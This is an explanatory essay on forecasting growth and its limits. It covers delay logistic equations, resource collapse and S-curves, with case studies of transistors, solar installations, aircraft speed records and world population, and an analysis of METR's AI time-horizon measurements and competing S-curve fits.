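When the population reaches K, it keeps growing because the balancing loop is still responding to an earlier, smaller population. Growth stops τ later, when the delayed population in the equation equals K. By then the population is above K, and it starts to shrink. If it falls back through K, it keeps falling for another τ.

The outcome depends on k multiplied by τ. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (Rao and Preetish, 2012) derives the boundaries between outcomes by studying small deviations from the ceiling. In the table, the doubling time is the one the population would have without a ceiling.

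| k × delay | Length of the delay | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.37 | less than about half a doubling time | approaches the ceiling smoothly |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | about 0.5 to 2.3 doubling times | overshoots, then oscillates less and less |
| above 1.57 | more than about 2.3 doubling times | keeps oscillating |

A small deviation X from the ceiling obeys dX/dt = −kX(t − τ). In a smooth return, X shrinks as e^(−st) for some positive s. Substituting this into the equation gives sτe^(−sτ) = kτ. The left-hand side is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, so a smooth return is impossible if kτ is larger than that.

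At the upper boundary, the deviation neither grows nor fades, as in X = sin(kt). Its rate of change is k cos(kt), which equals −k times the deviation a quarter of a cycle earlier. The delay must therefore be a quarter of a cycle, so kτ = π/2, or about 1.57.

Ruan simulates a population with k = 0.15. With a delay of 8 time units, kτ is 1.2 and the population settles at the ceiling. With a delay of 11, kτ is 1.65 and the population cycles indefinitely. In Rao and Preetish's calculations, the population settles fastest when kτ is slightly above 0.37, where it overshoots a little, so a small overshoot needn't indicate instability.

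These calculations again cover only small deviations. E. M. Wright proved in 1955 that every positive population settles at the ceiling if kτ is at most 1.5, and he conjectured that the same holds up to π/2. The conjecture remained open until *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017).

Faster growth can make a limit unstable even if the ceiling and the delay stay the same. With a two-year delay, a population approaches its ceiling smoothly if its growth rate k is 0.1 a year, overshoots if k is 0.5 and cycles indefinitely if k is 1.

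The cycles also become more extreme as kτ rises. When kτ is 2.5, the population in a numerical solution falls to between 0.1% and 0.2% of the ceiling in each trough and always recovers. With a ceiling of 1,000, a real population would be down to one or two animals. Fowler (2021), in *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae*, argues that if a model keeps a population very low for long, the real population will die out. His title refers to a rabies model in which rabid foxes fell to a billionth of a billionth of a fox per square kilometre before the disease returned.

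It is less certain how well Hutchinson's equation fits real populations. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept sheep blowflies for nearly two years and saw their numbers rise and fall every 35 to 40 days. Ruan notes that the equation reproduces a 40-day cycle only if the delay is about 9 days, but the flies' actual delay is about 15 days. A later model that treats egg-laying and adult deaths separately gives the right delay and still produces lasting cycles.

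But not every delay causes lasting cycles. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) reports that biologists criticise Hutchinson for inserting the delay without deriving it from births and deaths. In an alternative equation where the delay is derived that way, the population never cycles indefinitely, though a long enough delay drives it to extinction. Ruan shows that if at least half of the balancing effect is immediate, the equilibrium stays stable however long the rest is delayed.

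### Ceilings that fall and ceilings that rise

All these equations have a fixed ceiling. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation* points out that populations more commonly affect their own ceiling. Growth can then end in a collapse from which the population doesn't recover.

Suppose an island has 10,000 tonnes of lichen, and another 100 tonnes grow each year. A deer eats one tonne a year, so the yearly growth can feed 100 deer indefinitely. If a herd of 100 grows by 20% a year, it starts to use up the 10,000-tonne stock. The herd keeps growing at the same rate for 17 years, because every deer still has enough to eat. In the eighteenth year, with more than 2,200 deer on the island, the stock runs out and only the yearly growth is left. If the herd also damages the ground, so that only 50 tonnes grow each year, the island can feed only 50 deer instead of 100.

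Starting with 20,000 tonnes would postpone the collapse by only three years. By then the herd would have almost 4,000 deer, so the drop would be larger.

isee systems' *Limits to Growth*, an article by a maker of modelling software, gives the deer of the Kaibab plateau and St. Matthew Island as real examples of collapse after overgrazing. It separates the flow of resources, which sets the level a population can sustain, from the stock of unused resources, which lets the population rise above that level for a while. In its model of an epidemic with recovery, the number of sick people rises steeply and then falls to zero, because the disease uses up its stock of susceptible people. If ten new susceptible people arrive every day, the number of sick settles at about 50 instead.

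Innovation can instead raise the ceiling. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years, and each can reach ten times the performance of the one before. Performance rises along one S-curve, flattens as that technology nears its ceiling, and rises again along the next. On a logarithmic scale, the record looks like a staircase up close, but over a century it looks like a straight line, with growth of about 26% a year.

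That long-run rate depends on how often new technologies arrive and how much each one raises the ceiling, not on how fast any of them improves within its own S-curve. If new technologies arrived every twenty years, the rate would fall to about 12%. The straight line shows that successors have arrived regularly so far, but each flattening looks the same whether or not another successor is coming.

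Limits may themselves depend on earlier growth, as when a larger population clears more land for the next generation. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009) studies populations whose limit depends on their own size some time earlier. Such a population can keep growing forever in steps about as long as the delay, or it can oscillate indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether past growth raises or lowers the limit, and how strongly.

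### Limits on the level and limits on the speed

A limit on speed doesn't by itself stop growth. Ord notes that a quantity ends up growing linearly if it can gain only so much per year, and exponentially if its percentage growth rate has a maximum. A minimum generation time leads to linear growth if each generation adds a fixed amount, and to exponential growth if each generation multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor.

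A limit on the level stops growth, including super-exponential growth. Ord writes the general case as dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where A is the level and g is a damping term that starts near zero. The ceiling is the level at which g rises to equal f.

Suppose the loop with a growth exponent of 1.5 has a ceiling of 1,000, so that dA/dt = 0.1A^1.5(1 − A/1,000). Its growth rate rises from about 10% a year when A is 1 to 122% when A is 333, then falls to zero at the ceiling. Growth is still accelerating when fewer than two doublings remain before the ceiling, so a forecaster can't infer from acceleration that the limit is far away.

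Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, some much higher than others. The available training data may lack information that some skills require. Even the best possible neural network might use its computing power far less efficiently than another kind of algorithm could, and the best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. The highest ceiling would apply even to a perfect reasoner, which would still need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Ord criticises discussions that tacitly assume growth would continue to this highest ceiling, because it could stop much earlier.

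### Ord's four phases

Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would reach a limit on its speed before a limit on the level of capability, which would give it four phases. In the first, human researchers do the work and capability grows exponentially at their pace. In the second, AI systems take over more of the research, the rounds of improvement become shorter and the growth rate rises. In the third, the rounds can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. In the fourth, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

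In Ord's simpler version of Solomonoff's idea, with rounds of at least three months, the computers go through all four phases if their speed also has a ceiling. If that ceiling is a million times the computers' speed when AI researchers take over, they come close to it in the eighth year. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the plateau by only two and a half years, whereas human researchers, who double the speed every two years, would need twenty years to achieve the same thousandfold increase.

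The third phase appears only if the rounds reach their minimum length well before capability nears its ceiling. If the ceiling in this example were 10, growth would level off before the rounds had shrunk to three months, so exponential growth at machine speed would never begin. Ord assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. He notes that other rules can also produce distinct phases, though not necessarily exponential ones.

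### Why "every exponential ends" gives no date

People often answer a forecast of continued growth by saying that every exponential ends, which is true of anything that uses up physical resources. At 10% a year, a quantity grows nearly 14,000-fold in one century and about 190-million-fold in two, and no supply of land, energy or materials can keep up with that for long. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when ChatGPT had about 100 million users, draws the same conclusion from history, arguing that no self-reinforcing process on Earth has grown completely out of control in billions of years.

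This is little help in predicting when a particular exponential will end, because the early part of the curve depends almost entirely on the starting level and k. Suppose two populations start at 10 with a k of 10% a year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a million. After 24 years they have reached 100 and 110, a difference that rough measurements could easily hide. The first reaches half its ceiling after 46 years and the second after 115. To predict either date, a forecaster would need to know the ceiling from some other source.

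The general rule that limits eventually stop growth would hold even if the plateau were a thousand times higher, so it can't be used to predict the plateau's height. That depends on which resource runs out first and whether anyone finds a substitute. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests computing hardware, training data and the growing difficulty of finding improvements as possible limits for AI. It also predicts that generative AI will level off well short of superhuman ability until developers add capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. That prediction needs evidence about what those systems lack and how hard it is to add.

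## Past trends in computer chips, solar power, aircraft speed and world population

Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years for more than four decades, although sceptics kept predicting that they would soon have to stop. Aircraft speed records also rose steeply for decades, but the record set in 1976 still stands. On a logarithmic graph drawn in the early 1970s, both lines would have pointed upward. Looking at who did the work behind each trend, who paid for it and what they got in return helps explain why only one continued.

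### Computer chips

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip with more transistors can do more computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, or 35% if compounded continuously, which is the rate economists usually quote. From 1971 to 2014, it amounted to 21.5 doublings, roughly a three-million-fold increase.

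Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They inferred the number of researchers from spending rather than by counting people. According to the 2017 working paper behind the article, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided it by the average income of highly educated workers to get the number of such workers the money could have hired. That number rose by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year.

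Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have raised the growth rate from 35% to 630% a year. The growth rate stayed at 35%, so productivity fell by a factor of 18.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. The lowest estimate is still a large fall, by a factor of 8, and counts each firm's spending only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a factor of 352, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Missing data on early firms would also exaggerate the fall, so Bloom and colleagues included companies such as Fairchild.

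Research productivity fell 18-fold while transistor numbers rose three-million-fold. If ideas became harder to find only because chipmakers had already found so many, this implies a growth exponent of roughly 0.8 with a fixed number of researchers. Had the industry kept research at its 1971 level, transistor numbers would have risen only about 1,100-fold by 2014, and the doubling time would have stretched from two years to nearly eight.

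It would be a mistake to conclude that the return to research was low. Transistor numbers doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, so r was about 5. In Jones's equation, progress would have accelerated if the chips themselves had supplied the research labour in proportion to their transistor numbers. But people did the research, and their numbers grew much more slowly than the transistors did. (The value of r for AI software is far less certain.)

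Research kept growing because sales of better chips paid for it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the expansion was so large because information technology is useful almost everywhere. Each generation of chips could attract new buyers, whose money could fund the next. Firms also often treated the doubling as a target. That may help explain why the doubling was so regular, since a firm that fell behind schedule had a reason to spend more, as a thermostat turns up the heating when a room is cold.

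A forecaster in 1990 could have learned much of this from company accounts, including that the trend depended on research spending and that this spending was growing faster than the economy could keep growing indefinitely. If an economy grows by 3% a year and chip research by 6.8%, chip research's share of the economy doubles about every 18 years. That can't continue forever, but it can go on for a long time if the share starts tiny. The age of the trend alone was much less useful. Bloom and colleagues remark about the talk of a slowdown that "there always seems to be such discussion".

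### Solar power

Manufacturers learn to make solar panels more cheaply by making more of them. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Most estimates for solar panels are around 20%, so ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90%. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and the extra production lowers the cost again.

How fast this loop makes solar power grow depends on both the learning rate and how strongly buyers respond to lower costs. At a learning rate of 20%, a 1% rise in cumulative production lowers the cost by about 0.32%. For the loop to sustain exponential growth by itself, each 1% fall in cost would have to raise yearly installations by about 3.1%, because 0.32 × 3.1 is about 1. If buyers respond less strongly, the growth rate falls unless something else, such as a subsidy, adds to demand.

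The International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly *World Energy Outlook* became notorious for underestimating this growth. The 2015 edition forecast that yearly additions of renewable power of all kinds would level off at 144 gigawatts (GW), according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). The world added 800 GW in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The 2018 edition forecast that yearly solar installations would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2025 they had reached 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

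Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, charted the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s successive solar forecasts against actual installations. He concluded that the forecasts had been too low every year since 2002, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes the pattern on the chart, in which the IEA each year raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then again projected roughly constant installations.

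A journal study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the outlooks got total energy demand largely right but underestimated renewables, especially solar. Total demand has no learning loop like solar's. The Energy Watch Group, a Germany-based research network, complained in 2015 that solar had already reached the costs the IEA was assuming for 2025 to 2040. A model that sets costs too high for decades ahead leaves out the buyers whom lower costs would attract, and so most of the loop. The IEA can fairly reply that its outlooks contain scenarios based on announced policies, not predictions of what governments will do next, but that doesn't explain cost assumptions that were already out of date when published.

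For 2026 forecasters made the opposite mistake, and their forecasts were too high. In early 2025 BloombergNEF, a research company, expected 753 GW of new solar power in 2026. It cut this to 649 GW in December 2025 and then to 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November 2026 its forecast was 556 GW, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. The IEA expected 547 GW, which was 14% less than its updated count of 634 GW for 2025 and would be the first fall in over a decade. The IEA had got the direction right this time, since a year earlier it had predicted that installations would slow slightly from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

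The main cause was a rule change in China, which installed over 60% of the world's new solar power in 2025. Producers there now have to sell their electricity on the open market, at far lower prices than before. Øvrebø adds that, according to BloombergNEF, several other large markets are nearing saturation. Solar plants in the same region all reach peak output around midday, so each new plant lowers the price the others get, and at some hours operators have to switch plants off to protect the grid. Like the crowding term in the logistic equation, this balancing loop had little effect while solar power was scarce.

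The growth rate of yearly solar installations gave some warning while installations were still setting records. It fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*.

It is too early to say that solar power has reached its ceiling. Even 547 GW of installations in a year adds nearly a fifth to the roughly 3,000 GW that the world already has. The IEA expects annual installations to recover only to 632 GW by 2030, about their level in 2025, while SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW. The IEA's flat forecast resembles earlier ones that proved wrong, but it has better support this time because BloombergNEF expects a similar 658 GW and both can identify what limits growth. Cheaper batteries could loosen that limit by moving midday power to the evening, and which forecast is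 right may depend on how quickly this happens.

### Aircraft speed

The official speed record for aircraft was 755 km/h in 1939, 1,822 km/h in 1956 and 3,530 km/h in 1976, when the SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, set the record that still stands. If the record had kept growing at the average annual percentage rate of those 37 years, it would have reached about 28,000 km/h by 2026, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

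The aircraft speed record rose in a series of S-curves, one for each generation of engine. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay on predictions that growth is about to level off, identifies three or four generations, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its own forward speed to squeeze the incoming air. The SR-71's engines worked partly in this way at top speed. The essay suggests, tentatively, that ramjets reached their limit near 3,500 km/h and that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

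Heat is the main physical obstacle to faster flight. Air stopped against an aircraft's nose warms up roughly in proportion to the square of the aircraft's speed. In the cold stratosphere, it reaches about 120°C at twice the speed of sound and about 420°C at the SR-71's record speed. At double that record, it would reach well over 1,500°C. Aluminium, the usual material for aircraft, loses its strength long before 420°C, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. Hotter incoming air also limits how much heat an engine can add by burning fuel, and that added heat produces the thrust.

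In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, reached about 7,270 km/h, roughly twice the official record of 3,500 km/h. It doesn't hold the record because it couldn't take off by itself. Engineers could therefore build faster aircraft, at least for short flights, but they had no customer for them.

For decades, rival air forces paid for faster fighters because they could catch slower ones. By the 1970s, missiles could outrun any aircraft, and satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot. Airlines didn't replace air forces as buyers of faster aircraft. Concorde flew passengers at about 2,150 km/h from 1976, but it burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. It retired in 2003 without a successor. Each further gain in speed cost more than the last and attracted fewer buyers, whereas each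 new generation of chips could attract more.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of ramjets, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. The economic prediction is plausible because some of the evidence was public by 1976. The X-15 had stopped flying in 1968 with no faster aircraft to replace it, and the US Congress had cancelled funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. But the shape of the speed curve wouldn't have been enough to show that the trend was ending. Propeller aircraft were also nearing their limit around 1940, and a forecaster who took that for the end of the trend would have missed the jet engine.

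### World population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 estimates covering nearly two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero, so the formula gives an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula solves the growth equation with an exponent of about 2, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining before that date. The formula differed from the historical estimates by about 7% on average, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years.

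Von Foerster's equation implied that world population would become infinite in 2026, which he didn't believe. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he was using the equation to illustrate a point about population growth. It nevertheless predicted population well for more than thirty years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
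| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains why such an equation could fit so much of history. More people have more ideas, and an invention takes the same effort to create however many people use it. Better technology then produces more food, which supports more people in a reinforcing loop.

In Kremer's simplest version, output is A × N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population, and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Income per person is therefore A/N^(1 − α). Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so N^(1 − α) rises in proportion to A. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

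Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a percentage rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Together, the two assumptions imply that the population grows at a percentage rate of gN/(1 − α). A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, which again means a growth exponent of 2.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. On average, the growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The older estimates are rough because they rest on archaeology, but Kremer argues that random errors in them would hide the relationship rather than create it. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This comparison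 is better evidence for the loop than the fitted curve, because with a single curve for the whole world we can't separate the effect of more people from that of anything else that sped up over time.

The loop broke at the link from income to births. In the simple version, the population catches up with new technology at once, but people can only have children so fast. As technology improved more and more quickly, the population fell behind and income per person rose. Kremer cites several reasons why richer people have fewer children. When wages are higher, parents, and women in particular, give up more income to spend time raising a child, and people also spend longer in education. Once income had passed a certain level, further increases slowed population growth instead of speeding it up, which turned a reinforcing loop into a balancing one.

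*End of the world in 2026?*, a web article, compares the formula with the data and suggests that the formula failed because it leaves out finite resources. Kremer's explanation fits better, because birth rates fell as people became richer, whereas hunger would slow growth most where people are poor. The same article notes that a formula with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits the data reasonably well, so the 2026 date was never very secure.

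The world population's growth rate fell below the formula's long before the population itself did. By Kremer's figures, the population grew by 2% a year in the 1960s and by 1.8% a year in the 1980s. The formula's growth rate rose from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980, when it was already above the real one. But the real population had started above the formula's prediction and stayed above it for years. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that the population was still ahead in 1994. In 2026 the population is about 8.3 billion and growing by about 0.8% a year.

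A forecaster in 1960 couldn't easily have predicted when birth rates would fall, but could have worked out a date by which the formula would have to fail. The highest national birth rates are around 50 per 1,000 people a year. Even if every country had matched them and nobody had died, the population would have grown by only 5% a year, and the formula requires faster growth than that from about 2007. Ord's theorem on generation times also rules out the infinite population the formula predicts, because a human generation takes decades.

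### Why some trends lasted longer than others

The trend in chips lasted because of a feedback loop in which buyers paid enough for each improvement to fund the larger effort that the next one required. The industry was also small enough at first to multiply its research 18-fold. Solar power has had a similar loop, but it began to weaken when new plants lowered the value of the electricity from existing ones. Aircraft stopped getting faster because customers would not pay for more speed, although engineers could still build faster planes. World population stopped accelerating when better-off parents chose to have fewer children.

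All three slowdowns began where the feedback loop depended on someone deciding to buy or fund more of something, or to raise more children. Physical limits made further progress more expensive in some of these cases, but they had not made growth impossible when any of the slowdowns began. A forecaster should therefore ask who has to act for the loop to continue and whether they still gain from it. Forecasters can't learn this from an engineer's estimate of the physical limit or from a curve fitted to past data.

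A falling growth rate was an early warning for solar power and population, but it would have been a false alarm in the last years of propeller aircraft, because jets were on the way. The IEA's flat solar forecasts failed for a related reason: they assumed a levelling-off without identifying a cause. The growth rate can't show whether a slowdown will last, because that depends on whether the weakened link in the feedback loop can recover or be replaced.

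These four well-known cases are not a random sample. People remember Moore's law because it lasted a long time and the 1960 population formula because its prediction was strange, while thousands of technologies that improved for a few years and then stopped are little known. Two successes and two failures therefore don't mean that a new trend has an even chance of continuing. Even that count depends on the date, since solar power would have looked like a clear success in 2024. Statistical tests across many technologies are a better way to estimate the odds.

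Bloom and colleagues offer a partial check, because they also looked beyond famous examples. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample and by about 5% a year for crop yields, so chips were no exception. The explanations of why particular trends ended have less support, because it is much easier to name the link that failed after the outcome is known than to pick it out beforehand from all the links that might have failed.

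## Exponential or S-curve: what measurements of AI capability can show

Measured AI capability has risen steeply since 2019, and people who expect it to level off usually argue that the rise is the early part of an S-curve. Chips and aircraft speed improved along similar curves for a long time, but then aircraft speed leveled off while chips kept improving. Forecasting AI is harder still because the measurements are rough and the shape of the curve depends on the scale forecasters choose.

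### How close the two curves stay

Suppose a logistic S-curve and an exponential start at the same level and growth rate, far below the S-curve's ceiling. When the S-curve has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − s) times as high.

| S-curve, as a share of its ceiling | Height of the exponential relative to the S-curve | How far the S-curve lags, in doubling times |
|---|---|---|
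| 10% | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 |

At its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, an S-curve is only one doubling time behind the exponential it initially followed. The best-known measure of AI capability has recently doubled about every four months, so a trend at that point would be about four months behind the exponential. A company could cause the same delay by holding back one model for a few months.

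The ceiling is even harder to estimate, because the forecaster has to work it out from how much growth has slowed. If the growth rate of a logistic curve has fallen by 10%, the ceiling is ten times the present level. If the true fall is 5%, the ceiling is twenty times the present level, and if it is 15%, less than seven times. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them lead to very different ceilings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the Berkeley research non-profit publishes its measurements, gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to them.

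Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure the uncertainty in the fits. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is off by less than 20% in nine cases out of ten.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He compensates by trying several weightings of the data and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he considers bad luck within the expected error.

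AI measurements are far less accurate than that rule requires. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) puts the error on a single estimate at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. But the rule also requires data from at least half of the curve, and whether AI has got that far is the question in dispute.

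### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

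log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. METR estimates α and β separately for each AI system. The odds are even when p is 50%, so setting the left-hand side to zero gives the 50% time horizon, 2^(α/β).

For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is about 49 minutes. The 50% horizon is six times as long, or about 2.6 doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over that range. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds by about 40%, and the curve implies a 37% chance that the model completes a ten-hour task.

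Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that copied these values from METR's data file in October 2026, lists them with their 95% intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

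The intervals for neighbouring models overlap here, so it is uncertain even whether one improved on the other. The comparison also depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but nearly the same 80% horizon.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster.

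METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth has been faster recently. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the older tasks. The difference came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, making the trend line steeper. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

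To detect an S-curve when capability is at a tenth of its ceiling, a forecaster has to notice a 10% fall in the growth rate. Changing the tasks alone altered the measured doubling time by 20%.

The shortage of long tasks is a large part of the problem. The older set had 170 tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counted 66 that took a person 30 seconds or less. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, found only 14 that took between one and four hours, the range that then determined the best models' scores. The current set has 228 tasks, but METR still considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

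Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid human times for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. A statistician who works with METR has said that only about five of the thirty longest tasks have real human times. He had also heard that only about 60% of the estimates METR could check were within a factor of three of the measured time.

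The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. All the tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Claims of exponential growth in time horizons therefore apply mainly to well-defined software work.

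### An S-curve fitted to the time horizons

METR rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, dispute this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared.

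Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they measure the gap between the curve and the data. They minimise the squared error in minutes, so giving GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes instead of four adds no more to the total error than missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by four. A handful of models from 2024 and 2025 therefore determine the curve, and the years of growth before 2024 hardly affect it. METR instead fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The errors in METR's estimates are roughly proportional to the horizon, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithm.

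Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling, but their other figures imply an upper limit for it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Two months after that point, METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the fitted curve is typically off by about five minutes. Half the ceiling must therefore be less than roughly 2 hours 17 minutes, and the ceiling less than about four and a half hours.

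The data of Ge and colleagues stop at a model from November 2025, although METR published an estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Opus 4.5 alone wouldn't have refuted the curve, because the lower end of its interval is 2.7 hours. Later models are stronger evidence against it. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks, so a fair comparison should raise the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion, to about seven hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although its interval extends down to 5.3. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, scored at least 16 hours, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. So the first curve failed within months, even with the higher ceiling.

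Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mostly from larger models and more training data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and projected that reasoning ability would do so on 6 June 2026.

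They support the idea with a theorem about several technologies that multiply one another's effect and have evenly spaced inflection points. Before its inflection point, each technology adds about the same amount to the growth rate of the product, and afterwards it adds almost nothing. The growth rate therefore falls in steps as the technologies mature. It stays constant only if a new technology starts whenever an old one matures, as in a series of S-curves. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

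This model has a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for a version in which both abilities grow exponentially. The lower error does not show that the model is right, because it has more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and Ge and colleagues fitted and scored it on the same data. They concede that the comparison is unfair, since METR's line minimises a different kind of error. They present their model as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have refuted exponential growth. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still describe their goal as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

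Later AI systems could hardly test the second model, because it stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts seem to have been too low. GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks was about three and a half hours. Doubling every seven months, it would have grown to 6.4 hours by the time of Opus 4.6, roughly half of what METR measured. The two forecasts separate after July, but as of early October METR had logged no update since 8 May, so the time-horizon data end just before they could show which forecast is more accurate. METR's tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

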